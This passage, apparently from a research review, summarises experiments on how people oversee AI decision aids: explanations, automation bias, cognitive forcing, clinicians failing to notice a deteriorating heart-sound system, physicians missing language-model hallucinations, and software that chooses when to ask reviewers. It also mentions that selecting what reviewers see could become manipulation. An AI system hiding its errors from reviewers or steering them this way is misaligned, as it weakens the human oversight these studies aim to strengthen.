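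The team then tested whether marks on the X-ray would help. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 222 doctors received advice with or without an annotation showing where the problem was. The annotations improved the performance of the non-radiologists by 5.7% (p = 0.042) and that of the radiologists by 3.4% (p = 0.120). This supports the title's claim about non-experts, but the researchers did not test whether the two gains differed, and all the advice was correct. A correctly placed annotation can show a less specialized doctor something they would have missed, but this experiment could not detect whether a misplaced one would persuade the same doctor just as easily.

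### An implausible explanation

A reviewer with no answer of their own might still reject a bad reason. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, studied this with one task that people tend to know something about and one that they don't. In the first, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the second, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. Participants judged 32 cases before and after seeing a model's prediction, which came with one of four types of explanation or none.

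*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports that feature attributions led to more appropriate reliance in the reoffending task but not in the forest task. This fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to judge an explanation. But the evidence for greater familiarity with the reoffending task is that 83% of people in a pilot study said they knew more about it, which does not show that they had professional expertise. The two tasks also differ in other ways, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a task can be easy or hard regardless of how much people know about the subject.

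They therefore measured difficulty case by case. In their experiment, 200 people read short online biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A model's answer appeared above the biography, and for 97 of the participants, highlights marked the words that had counted most for and against it. Participants also classified some of the biographies without the model. From these answers the researchers took a, the share of people who chose the most popular profession, and calculated

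difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The difficulty score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 80% choose "teacher", the score is 0.25. The 14 biographies that the model got wrong had scores from 0.1, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where only 47% did.

On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlights followed the model's wrong answers less often than people who saw none. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose (p = 0.039), and on the hardest biographies the highlights seemed to make people follow wrong answers slightly more often. The evidence is not strong. Accuracy showed a similar narrowing that could be due to chance (p = 0.118), and when the researchers sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard, highlights made no significant difference within any group. Even on the easy biographies, people did worse when shown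 a wrong answer than when they had no model.

If the pattern is real, explanations help people most with the cases they could have answered without the system. A reader who can already tell that a biography describes a teacher will see that the highlighted words are a poor reason for "professor", but a reader torn between the two has nothing to judge the highlights against, as the argument about verifiability would predict. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that explanations will make review work, because hospitals and lenders usually want help with the cases people can't answer on their own.

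Easy cases still matter when there are many of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations could help people supervise the automatic removal of online posts, where most decisions are obvious but there are too many to make by hand. Checking floor areas in thousands of property records might be similar.

### What people do with a hunch

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they worked. Half classified biographies, and the other half guessed from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then again with a model that was wrong about six of them. They saw feature attributions for eight of the cases and, for the other eight, the two most similar examples from the model's training data, each with the model's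 prediction and the true answer.

Participants rejected predictions because they had a strong hunch about the answer, disagreed with the weight the explanation gave to a feature such as age, or saw signs that the model was unreliable. One participant with a strong hunch knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can be well paid, and so ignored the model's prediction about a driver's income. Participants with only a weak hunch tended to study the explanation, find nothing to object to, and accept the prediction.

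Chen and colleagues published the counts for each task. Combined, they show what happened when the model was wrong:

| Participant's earlier answer, without the model | Final answer right, with feature attributions | Final answer right, with similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

With feature attributions, people almost never caught an error unless they had already answered correctly on their own, and even then they gave up the right answer more often than they kept it. Some participants said that the colored words made them think less or read only the highlighted parts. Some of the changed answers may be due to chance, since people don't always give the same answer when they face a hard question twice. No group saw the predictions without an explanation, so the predictions themselves may have caused much of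 the shift away from right answers.

The similar examples worked differently because they showed whether the model had been right in a few other cases. When the model had been wrong about both examples, participants were right in 20 of 23 cases, including seven of the eight they had got wrong on their own. In the remaining cases where the model erred, they were right in 14 of 55. Examples can also teach people about the subject. One participant noticed that a biography mentioned the same organization as one of the examples, realized that the organization had to do with teaching, and switched from "psychologist" to "teacher". Appraisers use comparable sales in much the same way, which may be why the property professionals interviewed about step-by-step adjustments found the format natural.

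The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. In this sample, whenever the model was wrong about both examples, its prediction was also wrong, which made the warning sign unusually dependable. Chen and colleagues also note that Wang and Yin found similar examples less helpful than feature attributions, so the advantage does not hold for every task or every way of choosing examples.

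### Borrowed knowledge and expert doubt

Researchers can also test the effect of giving people domain knowledge. In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (Dikmen and Burns, 2022), non-experts took advice from an AI assistant in a simulator of peer-to-peer lending, in which private investors fund other people's loans. Some participants had access to knowledge identified by expert decision-makers. They relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, but they also trusted it less, and their overall investment results did not change. Lower trust may have led them to reject some good advice as well as bad.

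Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 60 participants. Some saw the knowledge on a separate display, and others saw it built into the assistant. Both accounts report that these participants relied less on wrong advice, but the thesis reports that their task performance improved. The two accounts may measure performance differently. Both show that people can resist some wrong advice using knowledge they have only just received, which is encouraging for a lender that cannot put an appraiser on every case.

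Clinical training seems to make people harder to persuade. The health-technology outlet DHInsights reported on an experiment in which a language model explained its advice about skin conditions. The explanations often cited features that were ambiguous or hard to see, but they sounded plausible enough to convince people without clinical knowledge. Clinicians were much more resistant when an explanation clashed with their own judgment. This resistance protects clinicians when they are right, but it would also make them resist a good explanation when they are mistaken.

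Seeing a system make errors early can make experts too skeptical of it. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), participants reviewed the output of an image classifier that made the same number of errors for everyone, either at the start or at the end. Experts who saw the errors first formed a bad impression that continued to lower their trust, while those who saw correct outputs first adjusted their trust to the system's performance as they went. Novices tended to over-rely on the classifier. By the same logic, a specialist whose first few sepsis alerts are false might later dismiss true ones.

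An expert who knows where their own judgment is weak can avoid some of this. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Experts who had first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, and they delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from theirs. The benefit came from deciding who should handle a case, which is a different skill from finding a mistake in an output. It is closer to what doctors need for complementary performance, which depends on trusting themselves most where the algorithm is comparatively weak.

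### Facts missing from the model's data

In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) trained a random forest model to price houses in Southern California from the street, city, bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area, deliberately withholding photographs. Participants from an online panel then priced 15 houses using the same facts as the model, and about half also saw a photograph of each house. All participants gave their own price first, then saw the model's estimate with a range showing its uncertainty, and adjusted the estimate as they thought best. The researchers told them that the model had not seen the photographs.

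The results cover 101 people, after the researchers had removed those with extreme answers.

| Average error | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| People adjusting the model's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |

When people could see photographs of the houses and use the model's estimates, their average error was about $15,000, or 9%, lower than the model's (p < 0.001). They also did far better than people pricing alone, so this is complementary performance: people and the model together beat either one alone. Without photographs, the improvement over the model was about $3,000 and could be due to chance. People didn't need professional training to benefit from the photographs, and those who benefited were worse than the model at pricing houses on their own. A reviewer who knows something the model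 doesn't can therefore be useful even if their own estimate would be poor.

The photographs made people's own estimates about $51,000 more accurate, but their adjusted estimates only about $12,000 more accurate. Some of what people saw may have overlapped with the model's inputs, because upscale streets tend to have upscale houses. People may also have noticed relevant details without knowing how much to adjust the price. Hemmer and colleagues report only average errors, so it is unclear whether the photographs helped people find the worst estimates or slightly improved many ordinary ones.

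Reviewers in a hospital or bank often don't know which facts the model has. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) tested whether telling people helps. Its 664 participants priced homes in Ames, Iowa, from a list of features, some of which the model could not use. They practiced on 12 houses with feedback and then priced 12 more without it. Some learned during practice that the model lacked certain features, and some also saw reminders of which ones while they worked.

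The reminders made people more likely to combine the model's estimate with their own judgment, but they did not make the final prices more accurate. People working with the model were more accurate than the model alone, whether or not they had seen any prompts. For participants who had spent less time browsing homes for sale, learning about the gap during practice made their prices less accurate, and the reminders offset this harm. One possible reason is that someone who knows only that the model has missed something feels free to change the price but has little idea when or by how much. A list of the missing features at least limits changes to houses where one of those features is unusual.

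### How much the reviewer could add

Employers can estimate from past cases whether reviewers know anything that the model doesn't. Guo and colleagues define the value of a new piece of information V, for someone who already has the information D, as

value = R(D and V) − R(D)

R is the average payoff to an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of signals leads to each outcome and always picks the best action. If D is the model's predictions and V is the reviewers' judgments, the result is the most the reviewers could add to the model.

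In an invented example, a missed case of sepsis counts as 100 points of harm, an unnecessary treatment as 50 and a right decision as zero. Treatment is the better choice for any patient whose risk is above one in three. A model gives the same score to 100 patients, 30 of whom have sepsis. With the score alone, the best policy is to treat nobody, which causes an average of 30 points of harm per patient. But the nurses have talked to the families and are worried about 40 of the patients. Sepsis is present in 24 of those 40 and in six of the other 60. Treating only the 40 leads to 16 unnecessary treatments and six missed cases, an average of 14 points per patient. Using the nurses' judgment therefore reduces the average harm by 16 points per patient.

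If the nurses had picked 40 patients at random, about 12 would have had sepsis, the best policy would still be to treat nobody, and the nurses' judgment would have no value. A low value can also mean that the nurses have useful knowledge that the score already reflects. In that case, asking them to study the same chart more closely would help little, but talking to the family might help a lot.

The value is an upper limit because it assumes that someone combines the score and the judgment perfectly, which real reviewers don't do. Guo and colleagues ran the same calculation in the other direction to choose the highlights in their house-pricing experiment.

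### Professionals who went along with the system

Working in the relevant profession doesn't always help people catch an error. In an experiment in Italy and Germany, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. They presumably knew a good deal about job candidates and borrowers, but bias against a group is hard to see in a single case, so their experience with individual applicants may not have helped them much in detecting it.

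The result for teachers is harder to explain by a lack of knowledge, because grading is part of their job and they can judge a student's work themselves. Yet in an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, they were less likely to correct a harsh grade when they thought an AI had given it. By contrast, the radiologists in the 2021 X-ray experiment relied on advice about equally however it was labeled. The teachers' behavior suggests that some professionals consider a machine's judgment more objective than a person's, or feel less entitled to overrule it, although this result alone doesn't show which.

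Knowing more about AI may not solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language-model suggestions with serious errors added in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received suggestions without added errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

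Professionals sometimes have useful knowledge but need encouragement to apply it. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by information systems researcher Tian Lu in which loan officers received recommendations from an AI. The officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the recommendations critically than when they accepted them automatically. The encouragement gave them no new facts about the borrowers, so at least some of the improvement must have come from knowledge or information they already had.

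## Whether reviewers notice a failing system, and what helps them

The experiments described so far tested whether people catch individual mistakes by a system whose accuracy stays the same, but a system's accuracy can also decline. A trained reviewer may miss a small decline, but one would expect them to notice a drop from 90% to 50%.

### A heart-sound system that stopped working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether 48 participants would notice a failing system. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 heart sound recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had set the recommendations by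 hand and made them less accurate in stages. Nine of the first ten were right, then six of ten, then five of ten, and finally none. In the last ten cases, the screen also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first ten cases to 58.3% in the last ten. The system's recommendations in the last ten were all wrong, so participants corrected 58.3% of them. Review never met both standards of success, because participants did worse than the system alone in the first ten cases and worse than people working without it in the other 30.

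Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the decline without prompting. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable. The other 30 did not report this, although they had received ten wrong recommendations in a row.

Half of the participants saw each recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened, recorded their own answer, and only then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. In the last ten cases, the group that answered first was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected answering first, a form of cognitive forcing, to help.

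That gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and individual scores varied widely. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of judging first runs from a loss of about 27 percentage points to a gain of about two. The result is stronger evidence that judging first did not help much in this setting than that it did harm.

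### Why participants doubted themselves first

The people who judged first gave initial answers of about the same accuracy throughout the experiment (p = 0.444 for the differences between stages). They often answered correctly, then changed their minds after seeing a wrong recommendation. Their confidence in their initial answers was significantly below its starting level by the third set of ten cases, but their trust in the system was not until the fourth.

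The researchers had told everyone that the system was 96% accurate in validation, a figure they took from published research on a similar system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this number led participants to treat a disagreement as a sign of their own error. They present this as a tentative reading, but some arithmetic supports it. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the system. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, and the probability that it is the system is

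(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 86%

A physician who believes the stated accuracy figure should therefore defer to the system in about six disagreements out of seven. If the system's accuracy has dropped to 60%, the same formula puts that share at 27%, and deferring is usually a mistake. The participants may have been reasoning sensibly from an accuracy figure that was no longer true.

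The published procedure includes no feedback on individual cases, so the main evidence of decline is how often the reviewer disagrees with the system. Under the same assumptions, the physician would disagree with a 96% accurate system in about two of ten cases, with a 60% accurate system in four, and with a system that is always wrong in eight. A rise from two to four could easily be bad luck or a run of hard cases. Reviewers who see the recommendation first may have no independent answer to compare it with. When reviewers judge first, software can count the disagreements, so the procedure could help a hospital detect a failing system even if it doesn't help the reviewer with the current case.

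Several limits of the experiment affect this interpretation. The system always deteriorated in the same order, so participants may have become less confident because they were tired. Tiredness is less likely to explain the fall in accuracy, because their unaided answers did not get significantly worse. The last ten cases combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated. The participants also had no patient to examine. Experience made no clear difference to the results, but 11 experienced physicians are too few to show that it doesn't matter.

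### Errors in written advice

A written diagnosis gives a reviewer more to examine than a recommendation of "normal" or "abnormal". *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial of AI-trained physicians that Sánchez describes. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o or ignore them and use their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received recommendations that included deliberate errors.

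| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages for the second group include three cases with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those as the other group, their first-choice diagnosis was right in roughly 62% of the cases with flawed advice. The trial had no group without advice, so we can't tell how many of these cases they would have solved alone.

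People do much worse when they have to find the errors themselves. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, by the physician Sam Ashoo (2026), describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact, in medical information from the same model. They found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The two results are compatible, because a physician can reach the right diagnosis without noticing what was wrong with the advice. But clinicians can't report a false statement they haven't noticed, and one that does no harm in this case may matter in the next.

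Ashoo divides checking a written answer into three steps: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, judging whether the model has interpreted them correctly, and judging whether the conclusion follows and suits the particular patient. The first step is quick, but the last can take as much work as answering the question from scratch, which leaves a busy doctor little reason to consult the model.

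### Making the reviewer think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt the habit of accepting an answer without much thought. It has precedents in medicine and aviation, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI system suggested answers and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavor. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

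Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The three forcing procedures did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
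| Meals where the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the system's errors that people corrected. But people who never saw a suggestion did far better on the meals the system got wrong, so forcing removed less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions. Accuracy over all the meals barely changed. Judging from the averages, when the system was right, about 67% of people picked the right ingredient with forcing and about 72% without it. Buçinca and colleagues don't report a test of that difference. If it is real, forcing raises overall accuracy only when the system is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

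Forcing has other drawbacks. Participants rated the system more complex with forcing (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), and those who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A popular design may therefore be a poor safeguard. With a 30-second wait per alert, a nurse who gets 40 alerts in a shift would also spend 20 minutes waiting.

The benefit of forcing may depend on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the system was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the whole task, including choosing the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so the evidence for an unequal benefit depends on the measure.

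Later tests have had mixed results. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users had to wait ten seconds before making their final decision when they rated their trust in the system above 8 out of 10. This pause improved their reliance and accuracy. When they rated their trust below 5, a ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the recommendation did not help. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of an explanation so they would have to work out the rest. The tasks were to find the shortest route through a network (264 people) and to correct spelling and grammar (210 people). People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still.

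Three forcing procedures failed in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, according to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026). People low in need for cognition, meaning those less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking, were particularly unlikely to benefit. In the pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts who recorded their own estimate first still moved about halfway to the system's figure on average, and further under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible when both estimates contain useful information, but a bad recommendation can then shift an estimate even after an expert has recorded it.

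Clinicians can also do worse when they judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion. In the randomized trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used an AI system for a first opinion scored 85% and those who used it for a second opinion scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher than the second-opinion group (p = 0.026). The system alone scored 87%, so clinicians had more to gain from following it than from resisting it.

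### Why the tests of cognitive forcing disagree

Whether reviewers notice a failing system depends partly on how easy the task is to check. In the meal experiment, the system overlooked food that was visible in the photograph, so a person who looked again could find it. People can also see a grammatical error or a shorter route. But a physician who listens to a heart sound again gets the same ambiguous evidence, and nobody can confirm on the day whether a patient will become violent. Forcing gives people time to check, but in some tasks they can do little with that time.

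*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people that support this. Over-reliance changed with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation, and the money people could earn by being right. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Forcing makes it harder to skip that effort. A good explanation reduces it, which may be why full explanations worked better than partial ones in the route and grammar tasks.

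Skill matters too, because thinking longer helps only people who can reach the right answer. People in the meal experiment could do so about half the time when the system was wrong. But a lack of skill can't explain the heart-sound result, since participants' first answers were better than their final ones. They lacked confidence, rating their own ability to interpret heart sounds at 3 out of 5 on average, and they had just learned that the system was 96% accurate.

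A high stated accuracy could cancel the benefit of forcing, because it gives people a reason to abandon the judgment they have just made. Buçinca and colleagues describe no comparable accuracy claim in their instructions. The way the accuracy is worded may also matter. In a medical task, Vicente and Matute (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*) told people the system's error rate, framed either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. People were less influenced by the system's mistakes when the risk of error was emphasized.

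The experiments also differ in what the comparison group sees. In the New York apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing the model's coefficients no longer did clear harm when people priced every apartment first, but those people set their first prices before hearing of any model. None of these experiments varied ease of checking, skill and stated accuracy together, so this explanation fits the results but remains untested. A simple way to test part of it would be to repeat the heart-sound task and tell half of the participants nothing about the system's accuracy.

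### The system's record on similar cases

An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so a reviewer can't use it to decide which outputs to doubt. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested an accuracy figure for groups of similar people. They trained a model to predict whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year, then trained a decision tree to predict where that model would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw the model's accuracy for the relevant group. A participant might read that the system was 80% accurate overall and 82.5% accurate for similar individuals.

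The 272 participants were members of the public. Each judged 40 people and learned after every answer whether it was right. The model was right about 32 of the 40.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

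Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, getting one or two more answers right out of 40. The overall figure made people follow the model more often but did not clearly improve their accuracy.

The researchers chose the cases so that the extra figure was misleading for half of the model's eight errors. When the figure for similar cases was low, as it should be for a doubtful prediction, the odds that people followed a wrong prediction were 45% lower than when they saw the prediction alone. When it was high, the odds were 88% higher. With the model's own confidence, the odds were 39% lower when it was low and 179% higher when it was high. Either figure can help people find the errors it flags, but it makes other errors harder to catch.

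*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses these results to recommend that clinical systems display their record on similar cases. It calls this information especially valuable when the system is "wrong but confident". The original data do not support that claim. In those cases, people who saw the record followed more wrong predictions than people who saw only the prediction. They followed fewer than people who saw the model's confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant. The original study also tested lay people on an income task, so the value of showing the record to physicians is still a guess.

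Unlike most explanations, the approach gives reviewers evidence from cases they haven't seen. Its main drawback is that someone has to collect the outcomes and decide which cases count as similar. Using a narrower group of cases makes the record more relevant but the accuracy estimate less certain. If the system was right in 33 of 40 similar cases, its record is 82.5%, but the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way. Old records also don't show a recent failure. If the heart-sound system had displayed its record from before the decline, participants would have had even more reason to trust it. A warning on unusual cases, like the message about odd apartment layouts, doesn't require outcomes, but it doesn't show how accurate the system is on those cases.

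### Keeping the two judgments apart

People who record an answer and then see the system's advice still have to decide which to believe. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure that removes this choice by having a person and the system judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the system's advice.

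The researchers tested the procedure by recombining more than 41,000 judgments from ten existing data sets, on subjects including skin lesions, colonoscopy videos and fake news. The procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the advice directly. The gain was three points in the melanoma data from Chanda and colleagues, where explanations had added almost nothing.

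In the same comparison, people who had already given an answer switched to the system's only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time. They changed their answers less readily than the heart-sound participants, which is further evidence that the effect of a first judgment depends on the setting. A tie-breaker who hadn't seen the advice sided with the system in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

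The procedure therefore makes reviewers more likely to miss a system's errors. Accuracy was about 12 points lower than with ordinary advice when the system was wrong, and about 10 points higher when it was right. Average accuracy improves if the system is right more than about 53% of the time, and the systems in these data were right 77% of the time. But the procedure is wrong for a hospital that mainly wants a reviewer to catch rare, dangerous mistakes. The same cases were often difficult for both people and the system, so a second person was likely to repeat the error.

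The procedure also takes staff time, because the second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for this role. A skilled tie-breaker helped considerably, but when people were barely better than chance at a task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, the procedure sometimes did worse than advice with an explanation. The test recombined old judgments, so it can't show whether people would work less carefully if they knew someone else might settle the case.

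### Choosing what to show and whether to ask

All of these procedures treat every case alike, or use one simple rule. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, propose software that makes the choice case by case. It learns from past records how accurate the final answer tends to be when the system decides alone, when a person decides, and when a person sees the advice in a particular form. For each new case, it picks the option with the lowest expected value of

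total loss = error in the final answer + cost of asking a person

The manager sets a penalty for sending an estimate to a reviewer, measured in percentage points of error, and can change it without retraining the software. Suppose the system's estimate of a house price is likely to be off by 12%, and a reviewer who sees it with highlights is likely to reduce the error to 9%. If the penalty is two points, the software sends the estimate to the reviewer, because 9 + 2 is less than 12. If the penalty is four points, it uses the estimate without review, because 9 + 4 is more than 12.

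For house prices, the researchers used the Ames data that Guo and colleagues had collected from 437 people. The software could use the person's first price, use either of two models' estimates, or ask the person to revise their price after seeing one model's estimate in one of three formats. Using the same model's estimate for every house was the best single policy, with an average error of 13.4%. Choosing case by case reduced this to 10.5%.

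Almost all of that gain came from choosing well among the three prices the software already had, and very little came from asking people to review anything. The software requested a revision in only 2.8% of cases even when revisions had no cost, and the error was still 10.6% when the cost was high enough that it never requested one. However, one of the three prices was a person's own estimate, and the calculation did not include the cost of producing it. A lender using this approach would need someone to price every home independently but would rarely ask that person to check the model.

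The size of the gain is uncertain. Gao and colleagues tested the software on the answers of 87 people whose data they had not used for training. But the data set contains only 240 houses, so most of the test houses had probably appeared in the training data, and the software might do worse on new ones. The revised prices also came from a simulation fitted to the earlier experiment.

A second test used 159 radiologists' real assessments of 324 chest X-rays. For each case, software chose whether to use the system alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the system's advice. The score was one minus the gap between the stated probability and the truth, so a radiologist who gave a 70% chance of a condition that was present scored 0.7. With no penalty for using a radiologist's time, choosing case by case improved the average score by about 0.025 over the best fixed policy. With a penalty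 of 0.02 per reading, the software involved a radiologist in 54% of decisions about cloudy areas in the lungs but in fewer than 2% of those about abnormalities around the heart. With a penalty of 0.10 or more, it never involved a radiologist.

These numbers come from only 65 test X-rays, but the difference between the two conditions is useful. A hospital could concentrate its radiologists on the findings where they add most, instead of asking them to confirm everything. It would still need to check some of the remaining cases by hand, because software trained on past performance cannot detect that a system has since begun to fail. Gao and colleagues also warn that choosing what people see in order to change their answers could become manipulation. Radiologists who see the system's advice in only some cases should at least know that software selects those cases.

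## What users say they understand, compared with how well they decide

Researchers often test an explanation by asking people whether it was clear and whether they now understand the system. The answers are easy to collect, but they only measure people's impressions. In the melanoma study, for example, explanations raised clinicians' trust and confidence without clearly improving their diagnoses. If an explanation can make people feel they have checked an output when they haven't, a hospital can't treat user satisfaction as evidence that review works.

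### Understanding before and after a test

Many people think they know how a bicycle works until they are asked to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people who use feature attributions. Their participants, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI, acted as private lenders on a fictional website. They saw 16 loan requests, each with a random forest's estimate of the risk of default. Details that raised the estimate were shaded red, and those that lowered it were shaded blue.

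Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant they could name the model's inputs, 4 meant they understood which inputs mattered more, and 7 meant they knew how much each value counted and how the inputs affected one another.

| When participants gave the rating | 107 people working alone online | 40 people with a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
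| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Six of the eight test questions asked which of five ranges the model's estimate would fall into for a new applicant. The other two asked which of three applicants the model would rate as most or least risky. Someone guessing at random would get about 1.9 questions right on average (6/5 + 2/3). The online group averaged 2.66 and the moderated group 2.85, about one more than by guessing.

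Writing an explanation was enough to lower the moderated group's ratings of their own understanding. People working alone kept their ratings almost unchanged until they saw their results, when two thirds of them gave a lower rating. A loan officer at work is closer to the people working alone, since nobody grades the officer's understanding of the model.

Everyone in the experiment saw the explanations before taking the test, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved real understanding. The questions were also about the model rather than the borrowers, and a person who predicts the model badly might still lend sensibly.

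Other studies suggest that the illusion depends on the person and the explanation. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people who saw SHAP-style attributions overrated how well they could apply what they had learned to new cases. But some users of SHAP in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) said the charts did not make them more confident, and six said the information about the model's mistakes only confused them more.

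### Explanations that people barely read

People can also feel informed by an explanation they have hardly looked at. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants gave their own answer, saw a recommendation, and answered again. The recommendations were right 73% of the time. One group got no explanation, while the others saw the weight of each input as highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

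In the round that tested bar charts and text, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer. They meant it to catch people who weren't taking the task seriously, but 87% of participants missed it. Across the whole study, people spent less than five seconds on their second answer in 44.8% of cases.

These participants were engaged with the task. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% once they saw the recommendations, and those who answered fastest did no worse than the rest. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer matched the recommendation. People generally took about half as long over their second answer when the recommendation matched their first.

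That is a sensible way to save time, but when the reviewer and the system make the same mistake, the reviewer has no reason to read the explanation, even if it might clearly expose the error.

People spent longer on the explanation when the system disagreed with them. The table shows how often they then switched to the system's answer. An ideal reviewer would switch whenever the system was right and never when it was wrong.

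| Participants | Switched when the system was right | Switched when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 34% |
| Experience with AI, text explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| No experience with AI, text explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% |

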